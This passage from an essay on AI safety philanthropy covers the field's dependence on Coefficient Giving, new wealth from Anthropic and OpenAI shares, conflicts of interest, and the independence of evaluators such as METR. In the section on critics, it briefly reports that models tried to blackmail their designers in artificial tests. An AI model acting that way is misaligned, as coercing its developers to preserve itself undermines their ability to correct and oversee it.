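Coefficient also named work that Good Ventures was poorly placed to support. Some conservative policy groups might not be a good fit for Good Ventures, and groups working on European policy benefit from having European donors. The statement was partly an advertisement for Coefficient's advice to donors who would give at least $250,000 a year. Coefficient said it could usually find these donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. Coefficient made that estimate itself, but it also admitted faults that an ordinary advertisement would have left out.

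In the statement, Coefficient put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, which matches or exceeds most of the estimates for 2025. Since spending was rising, Coefficient probably counted more kinds of work or more donors than those estimates include. Any precise figure for its share of the field therefore depends on which work and donors are counted.

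Many of Coefficient's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. Coefficient pointed out that this can work like a matching grant. If a group limits Good Ventures to a fraction s of its income, each dollar it raises elsewhere allows it to accept another s/(1 − s) dollars from Good Ventures. That is one dollar if the limit is one-half, and 50 cents if it is one-third.

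The limit protects a group if Good Ventures leaves, but it can also keep the group small. A group with $2 million from other donors and a limit of one-half would have to turn down $3 million of a $5 million offer. If every grantee had kept to one-half in 2025, together they could have accepted only $154 million of Coefficient's $400 million, because other funders gave only $154 million. In 2026 the other funders' expected $780 million would be enough to match $500 million from Coefficient, but in practice it would not reach the same groups in the right proportions.

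### Fortunes made from AI

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. One per cent of that pledge would cover twice the AI safety philanthropy listed for 2025.

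Anthropic's staff may also become important donors. The company has about 5,300 employees and adds shares of its own when they give equity to charity. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, reports that it matched early employees' donations three to one and that about half the staff take part in donation matching. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so grantees can have received little of this money yet.

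OpenAI's wealth is more concentrated. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26 per cent of the company and can appoint its board. Olson values the stake at about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company is worth $500 billion. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking from investors in December, the stake would be worth $325 billion.

Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff would together have about $370 billion for philanthropy. According to TNW, she assumed that they would spend 10 per cent a year, or $37 billion. Berger told Smith that this was four or five times the Gates Foundation's annual spending but less than a tenth of all American philanthropy.

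The assumption about spending looks optimistic, at least for the next few years. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, less than 1 per cent of even the lower estimate of its stake. The historian Benjamin Soskis, quoted by AsiaOne, thinks the urgency of AI may make these donors give faster than earlier ones did, but says few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

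It is also unclear how much will go to alignment. Charities working on global health, extreme poverty and animal welfare hope for some of the money too. If donors spent $37 billion a year and gave AI safety 1 per cent of it, the field would gain $370 million, nearly as much as Coefficient gave in 2025. At 5 per cent it would gain $1.85 billion, more than all the funding expected in 2026.

Anthropic itself may fund little independent research. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) committed 5 per cent of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the listing price. But the announcement said that research relevant to AI safety would stay inside the company because it has commercial as well as public value. Its main example of what the fund might support was helping workers who lose out from AI.

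### What happens if the shares fall

The new donors' wealth would rise and fall together. At least $250 million of the money expected in 2026 comes from a stake in an AI company. That is 14 per cent of the listed total, or 20 per cent using the lower estimate for Coefficient. The share is probably higher, because Longview and Coefficient also advise donors whose wealth may come from AI.

Moskovitz and Tuna, the field's oldest large patrons, also have a stake in its new source of wealth, as early investors in Anthropic. According to AsiaOne, their spokesperson told the New York Times that they had moved their shares to a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. This removes a personal conflict of interest, but if the non-profit has kept the shares, a fall in Anthropic's value will leave it with less to give. Most of the couple's past giving came from their Facebook fortune,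 and Facebook's parent company now develops AI too.

The delay to OpenAI's listing shows how quickly these sums can change. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). On 1 December EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the listing was likely in the first half of 2027. Investors had shown less interest than OpenAI expected, so it had cut the valuation it was seeking from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. On paper, that cut takes $39 billion off the OpenAI Foundation's stake, which is over 20 times the AI safety philanthropy expected in 2026.

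A fall on that scale need not reduce grants immediately, since the foundation spends such a small part of its wealth. A crash would do more harm to groups that rely on donations from individual employees, who may stop giving when they feel poorer. If a serious accident caused the crash, independent researchers would have less money just when there was more to investigate.

Donors can reduce this risk by giving shares to a charity that sells them and keeps the proceeds in other investments. The money would then still be there after a crash, and the donor could not take it back. Some may prefer to wait. When Anthropic's staff could sell shares in April 2026, they kept so many that buyers could not get as many as they wanted. That choice has paid off so far, but in July chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value. A research group that expects money from Anthropic's staff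 in 2027 would be wise not to hire people based on the November share price.

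## Do the earlier patterns hold for alignment?

Many independent alignment groups would struggle to replace their main patron, which is one clear weakness the field shares with the older ones. There is much less evidence that patrons have narrowed its agenda or weakened its testing. AI companies probably have more power over testing than donors do, because they control access to the models.

### What the research covers

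Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, found that AI safety research is a broad field. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, added papers connected to 11 influential ones, and kept 383 of the 2,783 candidates. They sorted these into eight kinds of risk, of which the most common was error caused by noisy or unusual data. The least common, "undesirable behavior", included whether an AI system would let people correct it, which is much closer to what alignment's patrons worry about. Most of the field's breadth may therefore come from engineers whom those patrons never funded. The search ended in November 2023 and left out most preprints and all forum posts, where much alignment work appears.

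Roytburg and Miller measured how separately researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025). AI ethics covers problems such as bias and accountability. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on either subject from 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were purely about safety, 2,959 were purely about ethics, and 609 covered both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of co-author links joined people in the same category.

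The split is real, but the links between the two sides are less fragile than some of the numbers make them look. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest chains of co-authors between the sides. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 per cent, so most of it reflects the general shape of the network. They partly blame separate "funding streams" for the split, but did not check who funded any of the papers.

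*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than those in governance or social research. One interviewee said "the safety groups have money and presence" at the conference where the team found most of its participants. But others described pressures that would exist under any funder. One estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000, while another had given up a $300,000 study of how people work with AI after losing a grant. Several had supervisors who discouraged research on human subjects. Colleagues may narrow a field as much as funders do, as with the early tests of Bell's theorem.

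How researchers define their field also affects what they study. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most safety researchers would say they want to prevent harm from AI, but in practice often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They add that such boundaries matter more once journals, departments and funding bodies adopt them. A patron could plausibly narrow a field this way, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not show that patrons drew this boundary.

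None of these studies isolates a funder's influence. The best evidence of narrowing is still Good Ventures' temporary withdrawal from research on digital minds. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an anonymous essay from June 2026, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety group, as saying the field has "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He was not a neutral source, because Coefficient had turned down his request for $1 million.

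*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) matched about 49,800 AI papers to their funders and found that work funded by large technology companies had growing influence on citations, even though its presence at top conferences was declining. Researchers could do a better study of alignment by matching safety papers to their funders in the same way and comparing Coefficient's grantees with everyone else. They would also need to follow the same people before and after their first grant, because Coefficient may choose scientists who already share its interests.

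### Who checks the results

Outsiders can use and criticise much of the alignment work that patrons fund, which was rarely true of Goddard's rockets. Coefficient Giving reports that national AI safety institutes have adopted tests it funded for dangerous biological and hacking abilities, and that Britain's AI Security Institute now does the kind of research that Redwood pioneered. Funders tend to report their successes, but in both of these cases outside organisations took up the work.

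There is less evidence about replication. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed thought that reports of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, often gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. A count of successful and failed replications would be more useful than one person's impression.

Independent evaluators depend heavily on the companies they evaluate. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with the developer. The other three covered Chinese models whose weights anyone can download.

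Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and to private information about how they used those models, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove private information about themselves, and any of them could have dropped out without METR announcing it. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not think particularly relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. METR disclosed all this itself, which is a good sign of rigour, but readers cannot know what the companies removed.

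Grants may protect evaluators' independence better than help from companies does. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed the tests in 12 African evaluation projects and who controlled the computers, money and models they needed. It counted grants as under the evaluator's control, because a donor cannot normally take them back during the funded period, but counted free credits from companies as only partly under the evaluator's control. None of the groups that designed their own tests without controlling these resources achieved more than partial independence. However, this method ignores grant renewals, when a patron has the most influence.

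### Rich believers and company shares

Critics of the field's patrons object to their beliefs as well as their money. Bo and colleagues summarise the complaint that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and longtermism made the field ideologically uniform and shut outsiders out. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism gives great moral weight to the far future. Roytburg and Miller describe a related argument, that attention to speculative disasters takes money and talent away from helping people AI is already harming.

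Coefficient replies that evidence increasingly supports worries that used to be theoretical. It points out that models have tried to blackmail their designers in artificial tests, and that in 2025 GPT-5 reached OpenAI's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. This is a good answer to people who think the risks are imaginary. It doesn't settle whether so few people should decide which risks get money, but Coefficient largely agrees with its critics on that point and has asked for more funders.

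Alignment has entered mainstream science despite its patrons' beliefs. Safety researchers published nearly 3,000 papers at leading conferences in under six years, and governments have set up institutes to do similar work. SETI and cryonics have nothing comparable. The patrons probably helped by paying to train people, but rapid progress in AI may have done more to make the subject respectable.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious threat to the field's standing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety. It says SaferAI's main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and that Anthropic consistently ranks first in its ratings. But SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, which is some evidence against favouritism.

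The essay also notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025. It finds no evidence that this has affected any grants, but objects that nothing guarantees it won't. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers the investigation and recommendation of grants, although no policy could give that guarantee. The essay also describes the same $336 million inconsistently, as Coefficient's giving to AI safety since 2017 and as its giving to all causes since 2011.

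*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that the lead auditor of an AI company should not directly own its shares, and that everyone else on the audit should disclose any they own. It does not propose a complete ban, because many people with the right expertise hold such shares. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators should keep full editorial control and refuse payments that depend on the result.

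*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. The two kinds of conflict could also favor opposite findings, since a donor who owns AI shares may prefer reassuring results while one who fears AI may prefer alarming ones.

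### METR's rules on money

METR relies on donations and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of the leading companies or at their direction, and takes no payment for evaluating the companies' models. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced METR's first large grant, about $17 million, which came through a general philanthropic initiative. Its other supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR's *Why donate?* says this range of donors keeps its evaluations independent and trustworthy.

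The rules leave some gaps. METR uses the companies' models extensively for free. It also receives money through Longview and through Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, so wealth from AI shares can still reach it indirectly. An undated post by METR's Elizabeth Barnes describes a looser and presumably older policy, which allowed gifts from company employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

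The stricter rule makes it harder for METR to raise money. Barnes wrote that METR's main constraint was hiring, and that fundraising limited hiring because AI companies paid so much. As Anthropic's employees become able to give away their shares, METR will turn down some of the field's most willing donors.

Other groups have made different choices. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that the group generally charges market rates but never accepts payment that depends on the outcome. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it. Apollo needs patrons less than METR does, but its customers include the kind of company it might have to criticise. Epoch AI gets most of its money from grants and donations but also has contracts with companies such as Google, according to its *Support us* page.

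### Which groups could replace their main funder?

METR could probably survive the loss of any one donor, although losing access to the companies' models would do it great harm.

Redwood Research is in a weaker position. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The fall may partly reflect accounting, because charities often record a grant covering several years as income in the first year. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and still had $6.5 million in assets, enough for about two more years at that rate. Those reserves gave it time that Goddard did not have in 1932. But the $36.6 million it received from Coefficient in 2025 was more than half of what Longview, the next-largest funder, directed to the whole field that year. If Redwood has expanded to match that grant, few other donors could sustain it.

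Small groups with a single grant and no reserves would close first. The field would continue, because AI companies and governments would still employ alignment researchers, but the companies would then check more of their own work. One person interviewed by Bo and colleagues objected that companies have "business incentives" to make their models look robust.

### How alignment differs from the older fields

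Alignment researchers study the products of companies that employ many of them and whose shares will fund many of the others, whereas Goddard and the SETI astronomers did not study anything their patrons sold. The closest historical parallel is Calico, which hired some of the scientists who had lost Ellison's support.

Alignment experiments are also quick and cheap compared with a search of the sky or a trial of an ageing drug. A bad idea can fail within months, so a patron's mistakes are easier to correct. However, researchers can test only the models that exist now. It is harder to test whether their methods will work on far more capable systems, much as cryonics researchers can test preservation but not revival.

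Governments already run AI safety institutes, whereas SETI lost its public programme in 1993. But several of these institutes may be unable to take over from a private evaluator. Adan and colleagues studied three joint tests by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each test also ran the models. In a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute designed tasks about fraud and translated material into Kiswahili, but there is no record of it running a model.

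Time may be the most important difference between alignment and the earlier fields. METR found that the length of task AI agents can complete doubled about every seven months over six years, and progress has since sped up. Even at the older rate, task length would grow more than tenfold during a two-year grant. If the most important work has to happen in the next three years, a patron with a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year has a 73 per cent chance of staying throughout, compared with 35 per cent over ten years. A short deadline therefore makes a patron's exit less likely to matter, but its blind spots and delays more harmful. Coefficient's slowness to expand technical research could do more damage than the same delay would have done in SETI.

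### Remedies

**Adding a second large funder** has the best historical support, since ageing research survived Ellison's exit and cryonics research has so far survived Kent's. But Ellison's reviewers often agreed with the public agency, so a second funder may protect salaries without widening the range of research. The main drawbacks are competition for scarce grantmakers and the unilateralist's curse. Having several donors also offers less protection if they all hold AI shares.

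**Capping one donor's share** at half would have cut Goddard's grants by about three quarters, to about $53,000, because only about $26,000 of the roughly $210,000 he received came from anyone but the Guggenheims. A cap makes sense for a group that already has several willing donors, especially an evaluator whose reputation depends on its independence. A new group with an unusual idea should probably accept the money even if most of it comes from one donor.

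**Matching grants** soften the effect of a cap, and Coefficient has occasionally offered to match other donors dollar for dollar. The older fields provide little evidence about formal matching, but Project Phoenix shows that a project can have several donors without getting a range of opinions from them. Matching also takes up researchers' time and favours groups that are good at fundraising.

Several independent recommenders could broaden one patron's judgement without creating a new foundation. The Guggenheims' committee shows that having many advisers is not enough, because none of its nine members built rockets. A patron could give several specialists separate budgets and let each fund projects that the others dislike. The main drawback is the expert time this requires. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* cites a review that found only a few dozen AI safety grantmakers worldwide, many of them junior.

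**Endowments** suit alignment less well than they suit SETI. Antonio's $200 million can support searches for decades, which is sensible when nobody knows how long a search will take. But if METR had put its $17 million into an endowment paying 5 per cent, it would have had $850,000 a year to spend. A group that expects its most important work to come soon would usually do better with two or three years of reserves.

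**Notice before exit** is probably the cheapest remedy, and the contrast between Ellison's grantees and FTX's shows its value. Promising every grantee one extra year of funding would have committed Coefficient to about $400 million at its 2025 rate of giving, payable only if it left. Coefficient would have to set the money aside in advance, because grantees couldn't rely on a bankrupt patron to keep its promise.

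**Public money** can sustain a field longest, as it has in ageing research, but it brings its own risks. Congress ended NASA's search after one year, and the Army classified the Caltech group's work. Some public funding for AI safety also depends on the main patron. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes a $10.9 million programme at America's National Science Foundation as a partnership with Open Philanthropy. Governments could add independence by giving outside evaluators legal access to companies' models, which no donor can buy, but evaluators would then depend on politicians to keep that access open.
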